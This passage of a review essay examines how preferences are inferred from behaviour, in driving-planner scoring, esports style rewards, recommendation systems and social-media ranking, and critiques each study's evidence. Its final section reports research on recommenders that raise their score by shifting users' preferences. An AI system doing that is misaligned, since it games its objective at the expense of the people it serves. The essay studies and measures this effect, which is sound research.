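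DriveCritic's accuracy also looks less impressive beside the simple rule of always choosing the recorded human path. The expert preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so the rule would have been right 78.2% of the time. DriveCritic could not use this rule, because its input did not identify the recorded path. Still, likeness to the recorded drive matched the expert's choices slightly better than a model trained on judgements did. Much of the training data also favoured the human path. For training pairs in which lane keeping and progress conflicted, Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better, and GPT-5 labelled the rest.

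Where only progress differed, the expert chose the faster alternative over the human's driving in 199 of 503 pairs, or 40%. A score based only on likeness to the human driver would get all 199 wrong.

DriveCritic was also not fully consistent. It changed its choice in 18% of pairs when the researchers reversed the order of the two paths.

### What happened when researchers removed the ambiguous pairs

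*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model with hand-written rules. The model selects which of seven rules are relevant to the scene, and ordinary code then calculates the score from those rules. For example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule when the car has to pass a stopped lorry. DriveJudge also learns from human judgements rather than by IRL.

For the comparison with DriveCritic, Sun and colleagues reused the 1,166 test pairs but removed 304 that they considered ambiguous, such as a choice between creeping forward and standing still, which left 862. They write that GPT-4 labelled the pairs and that people verified the labels. Song and colleagues instead report that their main author labelled the whole test set and that a language model labelled only training pairs, even though the two papers share authors. If a language model did make the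 test labels, agreement with them would partly measure how much one language model agrees with another.

| Method | Agreement on all 1,166 pairs | Agreement on the remaining 862 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the recorded human path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | not tested | 82.8% |

Removing the pairs lowered the accuracy of always choosing the recorded path from 78% (912 of 1,166) to 71% (608 of 862). The number of correct choices fell by 304, exactly the number of pairs removed. So unless some labels also changed, the expert had preferred the human driver in every removed pair.

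The expert had also preferred the human driver in exactly 304 of the pairs that differed only in progress. If those were the pairs removed, the faster path wins in every remaining progress-only pair, which helps any score that rewards progress. The results for EPDMS fit this explanation. It was right about 483 pairs before the removal and 487 after, so it must have been wrong about nearly all the removed pairs. Some of them may well have been ambiguous, but removing ambiguous pairs should not normally remove only pairs with one particular answer. DriveJudge's 82.8% may therefore overstate how well it would agree with people about when a driver should wait.

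In a second test in the same study, annotators judged whether human driving that had scored badly on the rules was reasonable in the circumstances. They considered 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows unreasonable, including some in which the driver ran a red light, cut a corner through the opposite lane or crept too close to pedestrians. A likeness score can't detect any of these failures. The researchers selected difficult recordings, so 15.3% is not an estimate of how often people drive badly.

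Given one reasonable window and one unreasonable one, DriveJudge scored the reasonable one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that rules work better when something selects which ones apply.

### Waymo's rater score

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, uses ratings to test planners in rare and difficult situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe the procedure:

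1. A model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths, and software narrows them down to a varied shortlist, usually of fewer than 12.
2. A trained rater picks three that differ from each other, including at least one that seems appropriate.
3. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The rater may deduct more when several faults occur together.
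4. A new planner's path gets the score of a rated path that it stays close to. Further away, the score falls steeply, down to a minimum of 4.

The threshold for "close" depends on speed. If a rated path starts at 11 metres per second or more, another path is close to it when the two are within 7.2 metres lengthways and 1.8 metres sideways after five seconds. The result therefore still measures similarity, but to paths that people have rated instead of to a recorded drive.

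The deductions are surprisingly mild. If raters apply them literally, a path whose only fault is a collision scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and wastes time. Raters may well be stricter in practice, but a planner trained on these scores would depend on their being so.

It is hard to tell how often Waymo's raters would put the recorded drive first, because they choose among paths that a model generated. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded paths average 8.13 out of 10 on the rater score. This suggests that raters sometimes preferred another path, but it doesn't prove it. The best path in a scene sometimes gets only 6, so the recorded path could match the raters' favourite every time and still average 8.13. The recorded driver was also not always human, since Waymo's recordings mix manual and autonomous driving.

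Xu and colleagues compared 19 planners and found only a mild relationship between closeness to the recorded path and the rater score. One planner was among the closest to the recorded paths but had a much lower rater score than most of the others.

Rowe and colleagues also used the rater score as a reward. They trained a model to imitate recorded driving, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on that reward. Its rater score on Waymo's test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99. As with DriveCritic, the reward came from judgements, not IRL. Because the model was trained to raise the same score used to test it, the small gain doesn't show that the driving became safer.

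*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) describes scenes in which a perfect score looks wrong. In one, a path that raters gave 10 does not yield to a cyclist, although the recorded driver clearly did. In another, a planner heads towards the edge of the road on a sharp turn and still gets 10, because it stays close enough to a path with that rating. Better raters might fix the first problem, but the second comes from how the score measures distance, so changing the ratings would not fix it.

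### Recognising a star player

Yan and colleagues' study of Counter-Strike 2, a team shooting game, compares IRL-style rewards with human judgments. The researchers worked with FNATIC, a professional esports club.

One study trained a separate reward for each of five leading players, using a GAIL-style classifier. The inputs were game records and short descriptions of the action that a vision-language model generated from video. The training set had only about 30 clips, or roughly six per player if they were evenly divided.

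For the test, the researchers collected 150 new clips from a single map and removed names, on-screen information and sound. Members of FNATIC's coaching team each watched 50 of them and rated, from 1 to 100, how closely the play resembled that of each of the five star players. The researchers also scored the same clips with the five rewards.

The right player had the highest of the five reward scores 84% of the time, while the analysts chose correctly 57% of the time on average. Guessing would give 20%. Three general-purpose vision-language models did worse than the analysts. With 50 clips, chance could easily shift the 84% by ten percentage points, but it would still be above the analysts' average.

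The analysts were better than the learned rewards at ranking clips by similarity. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the reference scores, compared with 0.39 for the learned rewards. The comparison may favour the analysts, because Yan and colleagues describe the reference partly as the raters' consensus, to which the analysts' own scores would have contributed. Still, ranking matters more than naming for a club searching among unknown players, because none of them is the star and the club needs to know who comes closest.

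Some clues in the clips had little to do with style. Analysts may have recognised players by the decorative skins on their weapons and gloves, which the researchers could not remove. The game records also include equipment, so a preference for a sniper rifle may have made a player easier to identify from the learned rewards.

Even a perfect result would not show that the rewards measure skill. The classifier learns only whether play looks like the star's, and its training doesn't use the results of rounds. An excellent player with different habits therefore gets a low score, and a weaker player who moves and positions himself like the star can get a high one. The raters can't correct this, because the researchers asked them about resemblance too. Yan and colleagues state that they are looking for players who play like the star, not for the best players. A club using these scores would need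 match results or separate ratings of quality to decide whether a similar player is also good.

### How far to trust the raters

A score's agreement with human judges should be compared with the judges' agreement with each other. A score that agrees with one expert on 76% of pairs is almost as good as a second expert if two experts agree on 80%, but much worse if they agree on 95%. Raw agreement can also mislead because some of it happens by chance. Two judges who each picked the recorded human path at random 78% of the time would still agree on 66% of pairs.

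Song and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one expert and did not measure agreement between raters. Xu and colleagues report no measure of agreement for Waymo's raters. Yan and colleagues write that a value above 0.7 on a standard agreement statistic would confirm that similarity of style is an objective property, but they don't give the value. DriveJudge provides the closest thing to a second opinion. In it, Sun and colleagues found no clear preference in 26% of the pairs from Song and colleagues, who had kept only pairs with a clear preference.

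Short clips make some faults hard to judge. Raters can see a near miss in a five-second path, but not a small increase in crash risk, such as the tailgater's. They may still mark him down because they believe tailgating is dangerous. Their rating then depends on their own beliefs about risk, which, like his, can be wrong.

Waymo's raters have the opposite problem: they know too much, because they can move forward through the recording and see what everyone else did next. If a ball rolls into the road and no child follows it, a rater who knows this may penalise a car for braking hard, although braking was sensible at the time. Other road users were also reacting to what the recorded car did. A cyclist whom the driver let through might have swerved or fallen if the car had kept going, but the replay can't show that. Hiding everything after the moment of decision would remove the hindsight,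 but raters would then have to guess how others would respond.

Watching a path on a screen is different from riding in the car. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis partly because people can't judge it reliably by eye. Basu and colleagues had participants ride in a simulator, but it didn't move, which may have made speed harder to sense. Passengers can say what they want from a car, but they can't judge small risks any better than other people can, and their ratings don't represent the interests of cyclists outside it.

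A stronger study would fit an IRL reward to each participant's driving. Participants would then ride in a real car that uses their reward, as well as in more cautious versions, and rate the manoeuvres. Several independent judges, unaware of what happened next, would rate the same manoeuvres, and the researchers would compare both sets of ratings with records of near misses and crashes.

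## Recommendation logs and a live trial: inferring satisfaction from clicks

Few people rate what they watch or read online, so platforms train their recommendation systems mainly on *engagement*, such as clicks and viewing time. A click shows that someone chose a video, but not whether they were glad they did. Several research groups have tried to use IRL to infer satisfaction from engagement data.

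### Whose reward?

In a recommendation session, the recommender chooses what to show and the user chooses what to click. Researchers can learn a reward from either one's behaviour, and the two rewards may conflict. For example, a recommender rewarded for each click may do best by showing another cliffhanger at midnight, even if the viewer would be better off going to bed.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation*, recovered the recommender's reward. They consider hand-written rewards too crude, so they trained a GAIL-style classifier to tell their system's recommendations from those of an expert recommender. They tested the system in Virtual Taobao, a simulation of shoppers on the retail site Taobao. The simulator came with no expert recommender, so they trained one inside it, with clicks as the reward. Their own system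 received the simulator's reward as well as the classifier's score. It reached a click rate of 0.643 and generally beat four other methods. But both the expert and the system were trained on clicks, the kind of hand-written reward the method was meant to replace, so the result shows that imitating a recommender that is good at getting clicks also gets clicks.

In a follow-up, *Generative Adversarial Reward Learning for Generalized Behavior Tendency Inference*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that shopping is a noisy sign of what people want, since a discount may prompt someone to add items to their cart at random.

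Lechiakh and Maurer (2021), in *FEBR*, learned from experts instead. The experts watch and rate videos on their own subject, as a doctor might with videos about COVID-19, and maximum-entropy IRL infers a reward from their choices and ratings. The system then finds the recorded expert session most similar to a user's and recommends what the expert policy would show there. Experts can rate only a tiny fraction of a platform's videos, so the system learns a reward instead of just promoting the videos they liked.

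Simulated users watched videos of much higher quality than they did with standard methods, while their total watch time stayed almost the same. The experts' own ratings defined quality, and Lechiakh and Maurer assume that the experts are reliable and ethical, leaving aside disagreement between them. The choice of experts therefore determines what counts as quality, and IRL only extends their ratings to videos they have not rated. This value judgement is at least easy to see, so someone who distrusts the experts knows what to object to.

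The user's own reward is the hardest to check. Li, de Rijke and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, proposed learning it from interaction logs and tested this on 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum. Exhibits about death had a weight of 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, which the researchers found intuitive because children are curious about scary things. That may be true, but the logs record only which exhibits visitors looked at, in what order and for how long, so we can't tell from them whether a child who looked at a mummy for two minutes was fascinated or frightened.

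*MTRec* (2025) applies the same idea to online platforms, and it includes a live trial.

| Study | Whose choices the reward explains | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A recommender trained to get clicks | Simulated clicks |
| Lechiakh and Maurer | Experts assumed to be reliable | Experts' ratings and simulated watch time |
| *MTRec* | Users | Predicted reviews, simulated clicks and real viewing time |

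### How MTRec estimates a "mental reward"

MTRec opens with the example of someone who clicks on a news article because of its headline and feels uncomfortable after reading it. The paper calls the private feeling that follows each action a *mental reward*. It assumes that this feeling influences what users do next and that they act to maximise its total over time.

In their model, the state is the user's history plus the item now on display, and the action is a positive response, such as a click, or a negative one, such as a skip. Their starting point is inverse Q-learning, which avoids solving the whole decision problem again for every guess at the reward. It estimates the long-run value $Q$ directly and then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the reward:

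$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta V(s')$$

The method chooses the $Q$ that maximizes the likelihood of the recorded responses minus a penalty proportional to the average squared reward. It uses this penalty, rather than an anchor action, to select one of the many rewards that fit the responses. The penalty favors small rewards, which are convenient for training, but there is no particular reason to think they describe the user better.

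MTRec's new feature is a *distributional* model, which estimates ten equally likely values for each response instead of one. The same video might please someone one evening and annoy them the next, so a range of values is realistic. But in the exponential formula, the probability of a click depends only on the average value, so clicks can't show how widely the values spread around it.

The researchers then use the mental reward to train an ordinary recommender. If $F$ is the recommender's predicted probability of a click, the new training loss is

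$$\text{usual loss} - \kappa\,[F \times r(\text{click}) + (1-F) \times r(\text{skip})]$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the mental reward counts. The extra term raises the predicted probability of a click wherever clicking has a higher mental reward than skipping, and lowers it elsewhere. The usual loss still trains the recommender to predict clicks.

### The misleading headline

The method has trouble with misleading headlines, the case that motivates it. Suppose a user clicks on such a headline half the time, so clicking and skipping have the same long-run value. The article is so disappointing that it lowers the value of the rest of the session by 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives clicking an immediate reward 0.9 points higher than skipping, to offset the later loss.

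That would be correct if the user knew what the article was like and clicked anyway, but it is backwards if the headline fooled the user. The model then treats a false belief as a preference, as it could with the tailgater.

The log contains only one next state for each item, the one that followed the user's real response. If the researchers use that state for both responses, as their formula suggests, the future value cancels out and the difference between the two rewards is just the log odds of a click. A headline that users click 80% of the time gets a difference of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, whether they enjoy the article or regret clicking.

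Regret can still affect the estimate if disappointed users stop clicking on similar headlines, because the predicted click rate then falls. An ordinary click predictor can learn this drop too. But a user who is disappointed every time and keeps clicking looks the same as a satisfied one.

### Better predictions of Amazon reviews

The first tests added MTRec to eight existing recommenders and used Amazon records for books and electronics from 1996 to 2014. The table shows the results for one of them, DIN, on electronics.

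| Training | AUC | NCIS |
|---|---|---|
| DIN alone | 0.8523 | 0.6044 |
| With a single-valued mental reward | 0.8533 | 0.8168 |
| With MTRec's distributional reward | 0.8542 | 0.8728 |

AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Out of 10,000 such pairs, MTRec puts about 19 more in the right order than DIN alone. AUC rose for all eight recommenders on both sets of products, but only by between 0.0003 and 0.0146. The distributional version had a higher AUC than the single-valued one in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

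NCIS rose much more, by 44% for DIN, and the researchers connect this to their aim of increasing users' satisfaction and long-term engagement. NCIS is a weighted average that favours models likely to follow long user histories. Each history's weight is the product of the click probabilities the model predicts for the items in it, up to a cap.

A model can raise this score by predicting more clicks. For example, if one user has a history of 5 items and another has 20, a model that predicts an 80% chance of a click for every item gives them weights of $0.8^5$ and $0.8^{20}$, and the weighted average length is 5.5. If it predicts 90% for every item, the average is 7.6. (This ignores the cap and a correction for the score of the untrained model.) Neither model ranks any item above any other, so they would recommend equally well. An increase in NCIS with hardly any change in AUC would be expected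 if MTRec mainly raised the predictions, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

The positive action in this test was writing a review, so an angry review apparently counted as much as a grateful one. Amazon reviewers also give one to five stars. The researchers write that evaluating the mental reward directly is "almost impossible" because nobody has the true values, but they could have checked whether it was higher for reviews with more stars. Stars are an imperfect measure of satisfaction, but a much better one than whether someone wrote a review.

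### More clicks from simulated shoppers

The second test used the same simulator as Chen and colleagues. The researchers collected 100,000 "high-quality" sessions, defined as having an average click rate above 0.5, and learned a mental reward from them. They then trained two recommenders with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, adding the mental reward to the simulator's own reward with a weight of 0.2. The click rate rose from 0.5435 to 0.678 with PPO and from 0.7055 to 0.909 with SAC.

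These large gains may well be useful to an engineer who wants more clicks. The researchers conclude that mental rewards provide more useful information about users' real preferences. But they selected the sessions for high click rates, learned a reward from those sessions, and measured success by click rates. The simulated shoppers also have no satisfaction to infer.

### Low rewards for things people chose

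The researchers also looked for indirect signs that the mental reward measures what they intended. Many chosen actions in the data had a low mental reward, although one would expect people to get a fairly high reward from what they choose. The researchers interpret this as a mismatch between actions and real preferences, as with the misleading headline, and treat it as evidence for the model.

Regret could produce this pattern, but so could an accurate model of users who never regret anything. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% chance of a click on each of 1,000 videos. Users will click on about 100 of them, and each of those clicks will have a low estimated value relative to skipping, even if the user loved the video. A missing feature has the same effect. If a user clicks on a video because a friend recommended it, a model without data on the friend's recommendation will give that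 click a low probability.

It is also hard to see what result would have counted against the model. High rewards for chosen actions would have matched the expectation that people like what they choose, and low rewards count as evidence of regret. A better test would ask people how satisfied they were with items that had the same predicted click rate but different mental rewards. If the low-reward items had disappointed people more often, the reward would contain information about satisfaction that clicks do not.

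The other sign was that the average mental reward fell over the first ten steps of users' records for Amazon books. The researchers suggest that users get tired while using the system, which is an odd explanation because each step is a book review and the ten reviews could be spread over several years.

### Seven per cent more viewing

The strongest evidence is a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. The test compared the platform's existing recommender, which had learned from whether users clicked on videos, with a version also trained with the mental reward. Average viewing time was about 7% higher with the new version.

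Unlike most studies of learned rewards, this one has a result from real users. If the platform assigned users at random, the new training caused the extra viewing. The result also shows that a reward learned entirely from existing logs can change what a large platform's users do. The researchers report confidence intervals for the simulated click rates but mention none for the 7% figure, so its precision is unclear.

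The trial doesn't show that the mental reward raised viewing time *because* it measures satisfaction. The old recommender had learned only from clicks, and many other additions might have increased viewing too. A third group whose recommender was trained directly on viewing time would have shown whether IRL improved on that simpler approach.

More viewing is not necessarily better for the viewer either. Someone who used to watch for an hour now watches about four minutes more, perhaps because the videos are better or because it has become harder to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models how people with inconsistent preferences can have long sessions that benefit them very little. A one-week trial is also too short to show whether people later regret the time or leave the platform.

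During the trial, the platform could have distinguished between these possibilities by asking a random sample of users in both groups, say the next morning, whether their time had been well spent. If 60% normally say yes, about 38,000 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. As the researchers note, few users volunteer ratings, which makes ratings a poor source of training data. But checking a model takes far fewer answers than training one, and this platform has tens of millions of users a day.

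The same answers would also show whether the mental reward predicts satisfaction better than clicks and viewing time do. But people may answer surveys as they think they should, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. The researchers acknowledge that they have no systematic way to evaluate the reward, and they plan large-scale human studies.

### Stopping as the zero point

Serial fiction gives researchers a plausible anchor, which MTRec's logs lack. Many platforms publish novels a chapter at a time and use what *The Cost of Free* (Choi, Rhee and colleagues, 2023) calls wait-for-free pricing. Readers can pay for the next chapter now, wait to get it for free, or give up on the story.

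Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, modelled these choices with 15 months of reading and payment records from one platform. Their method extends AIRL by sorting readers into groups with different rewards and by allowing rewards to depend on actions, which the original AIRL proof does not allow. According to the documentation for *AIRL-Het*, econirl's implementation of the method, this is possible because giving up earns every reader a reward of zero at every point in the story, and nothing of value follows it. Giving up is therefore an anchor action, like a firm's decision to stay out of a market in *Deep PQR* (2020).

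With that assumption, the share of readers who give up reveals the value of continuing:

$$V(s) = -\log \pi(\text{give up}\,|\,s)$$

Suppose that after chapter 10, 80% of readers pay for the next chapter, 15% wait and 5% give up. The long-run value of paying to read on is $\log(0.80/0.05)$, or 2.77. If 10% give up after chapter 11, the value of being there is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the immediate reward for paying for and reading chapter 11 is $2.77 - 0.9 \times 2.30$, or 0.70. Unlike MTRec's rewards, this number has a definite meaning. It measures how much better reading the chapter is than giving up, after subtracting the cost of paying for it.

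The learned rewards are measured relative to stopping, whose reward the model fixes at zero. But giving up a novel probably isn't worth the same to a student with an exam tomorrow as to a passenger on a long flight. A cliffhanger may also work partly by making it unpleasant to stop, and the model records that unpleasantness as extra enjoyment of the next chapter. And a reader who seems to have given up may come back a month later, although the model assumes that giving up is permanent.

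In a test on simulated readers whose true rewards were known, the package put 89.5% of them in the right group. Its predictions for new conditions led to a maximum loss of 0.119 when the dynamics changed, compared with 0.015 when a reward changed and 0.007 when an option disappeared. This matters for serial fiction because changing the waiting time is likely to be a change in dynamics. The package gives no standard errors, so users can't easily tell how precise its estimates are.

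### Using the estimates to set prices

Lee and colleagues found two main groups, which they call Pay & Read and Wait & Read, that together accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In simulations of different policies, free access could lead the same reader to buy more later, delays could shift readers towards paying, and prices based on each chapter's content would bring in more money while preserving overall usage.

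Some of these changes may benefit everyone, since readers presumably like free chapters and revenue can pay for more writing. But readers can be worse off even if usage stays the same. Suppose a reader would pay up to 50 cents for most chapters but up to $2 for the one after a cliffhanger. At a flat price of 50 cents, that chapter is worth $1.50 more to the reader than it costs. If the platform knows about the cliffhanger and charges $1.90, the reader still buys the chapter but gains only 10 cents, and the other $1.40 goes to the platform. The better the platform knows what the reader wants, the closer it can set the price to the most the reader would pay.

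Evidence from real changes in waiting times suggests that cliffhangers affect what people pay for. In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir studied a natural experiment covering 10,000 series and more than a million users of a US fiction platform. Shorter waits substantially increased reading. Moderate cuts to the wait could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce paid reading because more readers waited for the free chapter. Strong cliffhangers weakened this reduction because readers then paid even when the wait was short. The study is better evidence than a simulation, but it too measured reading and revenue, not whether readers were glad to have read more.

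*Paying More to Consume Less?*, a research summary from Temple University's Fox School, reports Xueming Luo's finding that a third of customers on a web-book platform paid by the chapter even though a monthly subscription would have been cheaper for the amount they read. Luo's model of their behaviour suggests that they accepted the higher price because it motivated them to read fewer chapters. A platform that had learned these readers' rewards could use them to predict which free chapter would draw a reader back in, or to decide when to offer a reading limit.

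## Surveys, experiments and simulations: what users choose and what they say they want

Some readers pay more per chapter so that they will read fewer chapters, a wish that their reading records alone don't show. To find out how common such wishes are, researchers need a measure of preference in addition to behaviour, and the simplest is to ask people.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

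*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter chose for its users with what those users said they wanted. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes, and favoured tweets with high predicted engagement. It did not use IRL, but it relied on the same assumption that people reveal what they want by what they do.

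The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that nobody read them early. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed typically vary).

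| Participants' answers | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

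If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed 63% of the time. Participants would prefer the ranked tweet 52% of the time overall, but only 45% when both tweets were political.

Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform. They spend that extra time on tweets they say they like barely more than those in the alternative feed, and on political tweets they like less. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but participants still slightly preferred their ranked feeds, so it doesn't show that people dislike ranked feeds in general. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. Twitter's ranked feed can also include tweets from accounts a user doesn't follow, so participants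 may have disliked some political tweets because they came from strangers.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to see them. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty available, with ties broken at random. It had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

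However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A platform that followed these wishes could therefore give people a calmer feed in which only their opponents are attacked. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

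In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Hostile tweets became much rarer, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. With three possible scores for about twenty tweets, many must tie, so the tie-breaking rule has a lot of influence. The rule rests on the researchers' own judgement that hostility is bad. Many people would share that judgement, but it doesn't follow from the participants' answers.

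The small pool of tweets may make the drawback look worse than it would be on a real platform. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the tweets, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side to choose from.

### Likes, reposts and arguments

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided the difficulty about strangers by looking only at posts from accounts that people followed. In autumn 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and compared each person's stated values with those a language model detected in the posts, using a standard list of 19 values that includes tradition, caring and preserving nature.

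The values in posts from accounts people followed matched their own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking favoured correlated at −0.15 with people's own, so the ranking tended to promote posts expressing values that the user ranked lower. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

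How closely engagement matched people's values also depended on the kind of engagement. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, presumably because people often reply to disagree. Yet X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

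IRL would have the same problem. A reward fitted to someone's likes could indicate that they want agreement, while one fitted to their replies could indicate that they want arguments.

The evidence on replies is limited, however, because it comes from 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. The researchers acknowledge that the loop still needs a causal test. A mismatch in values also doesn't necessarily mean dissatisfaction, because someone who argues with posts about tradition may consider it time well spent.

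### A user of two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, explains how engagement and welfare can separate even on a platform that only wants to make its users happy. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Four numbers determine a session:

- $v$ is the value of each item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
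- $W$ is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that it gets nothing from the session, but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. So

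$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self foresees all this, and stays away from the platform if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose each video is worth 2, the time is worth 1 elsewhere, and the reflective self wants five videos on average ($q = 0.8$).

| Change to the videos | Videos viewed | Net benefit |
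|---|---|---|
| None ($p = 0$) | 5 | 5 |
| They stay interesting for longer ($q = 0.875$) | 8 | 8 |
| They are harder to stop ($p = 0.75$) | 8 | 2 |
| They are harder still to stop ($p = 0.83$) | 10 | 0 |
| They are almost impossible to stop ($p = 0.9$) | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, sessions get longer until the benefit reaches zero, and then the user suddenly quits. The 7% rise in viewing in MTRec's trial is ambiguous in the same way. Starting from the first row, a 7% longer session could mean 7% more benefit or 7% less.

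A platform could ask people how many videos they had meant to watch. In the third row, they would say five on average, and the platform could infer from the three unwanted videos that $p$ is 0.75. It could also check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions.

But a platform shouldn't aim only to minimise unwanted viewing, because that is zero when nobody visits. Videos that are hard to stop may also be more valuable. If the value of a video rises steadily from 2 to 3 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the net benefit peaks at about 6.5, when $p$ is 0.55 and people watch 1.2 videos more than they meant to.

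The model is theoretical and isn't based on data. It also assumes that a person's real preferences are those of their reflective self, and viewing records can't support that claim about welfare.

### Would you rather not have been offered it?

In Milli (2022), *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, a thesis on inferring what people want, one chapter applies a theory of temptation that the economists Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001. In their theory, people first choose a menu and later choose an item from it. Write $u$ for how much someone values an item on reflection and $t$ for how tempting it is. From any menu, the person picks the item with the highest $u + t$, and the menu as a whole is worth

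$$\max(u+t) - \max(t)$$

The second term is the temptation of the most tempting item on the menu. If the person picks that item, the temptation cancels out and only the item's value on reflection remains. If they resist it, the effort of self-control lowers their utility.

Suppose three viewers can watch a documentary or a thriller late at night.

| | Contented viewer | Tempted viewer | Disciplined viewer |
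|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary: $u$, $t$ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Thriller: $u$, $t$ | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Choice when offered both | Thriller | Thriller | Documentary |
| Worth of a menu with only the documentary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worth of a menu with both | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The contented and tempted viewers have the same $u + t$ for every item, so they make the same choices from every menu. No viewing record can therefore show that the contented viewer is glad to be offered the thriller while the tempted viewer would rather it weren't on the screen. The disciplined viewer never watches the thriller but still loses a point whenever it appears.

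Milli proves that a method that assumes people feel no temptation cannot recover what they wanted before they were tempted. Asking people to compare menus of options can reveal those earlier preferences. Someone who feels no temptation never has a reason to prefer a shorter menu, so a viewer who chooses a menu with only a documentary over a longer one that includes it has revealed a conflict. Milli's algorithm recovers all such preferences over $n$ items using a number of comparisons that grows like $n^2 \log n$, or $n \log n$ for an approximate answer. For 1,000 videos, the approximate version needs roughly a thousandth as many comparisons.

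The method assumes that people foresee their own temptation. A viewer who wrongly expects to resist the thriller may be happy to have it on the menu, and would then look like someone who feels no temptation.

### Learning from "don't show me this"

Few platforms could ask millions of people to compare menus, so Milli also proposes a method based on signals that platforms already collect. It treats how much a user values a post as a hidden quantity, with likes, clicks, shares and replies as imperfect evidence of it. The method takes one rare signal, such as a user pressing "don't show me this", as strong evidence that the post had no value for that user.

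This signal lets the model learn what the other signals mean. For example, suppose people hardly ever like the posts they ask not to see, but reply to them as often as to any other posts. Then a like is evidence that someone values a post, and a reply is not. An engagement-based ranking might count both in the post's favour.

Milli applied the method to millions of Twitter users and used a qualitative evaluation to judge how well the model captured value. It is encouraging that the method works at this scale, but such an evaluation can't show how much better off users would be. The result also depends on what people mean when they press one button. If they use it to hide upsetting news that they would be worse off missing, the model learns that such news has no value.

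### Recommenders that change the people they serve

In the studies so far, people's preferences stayed the same while researchers tried to find them. A recommender can also raise its score by changing what people like. To help measure this effect, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses simulated users to compare an ordinary recommender with one penalized for shifting preferences. The table shows how well the recommendations suit three versions of those users when the recommenders train with full knowledge of how the users change.

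| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users have after its recommendations | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
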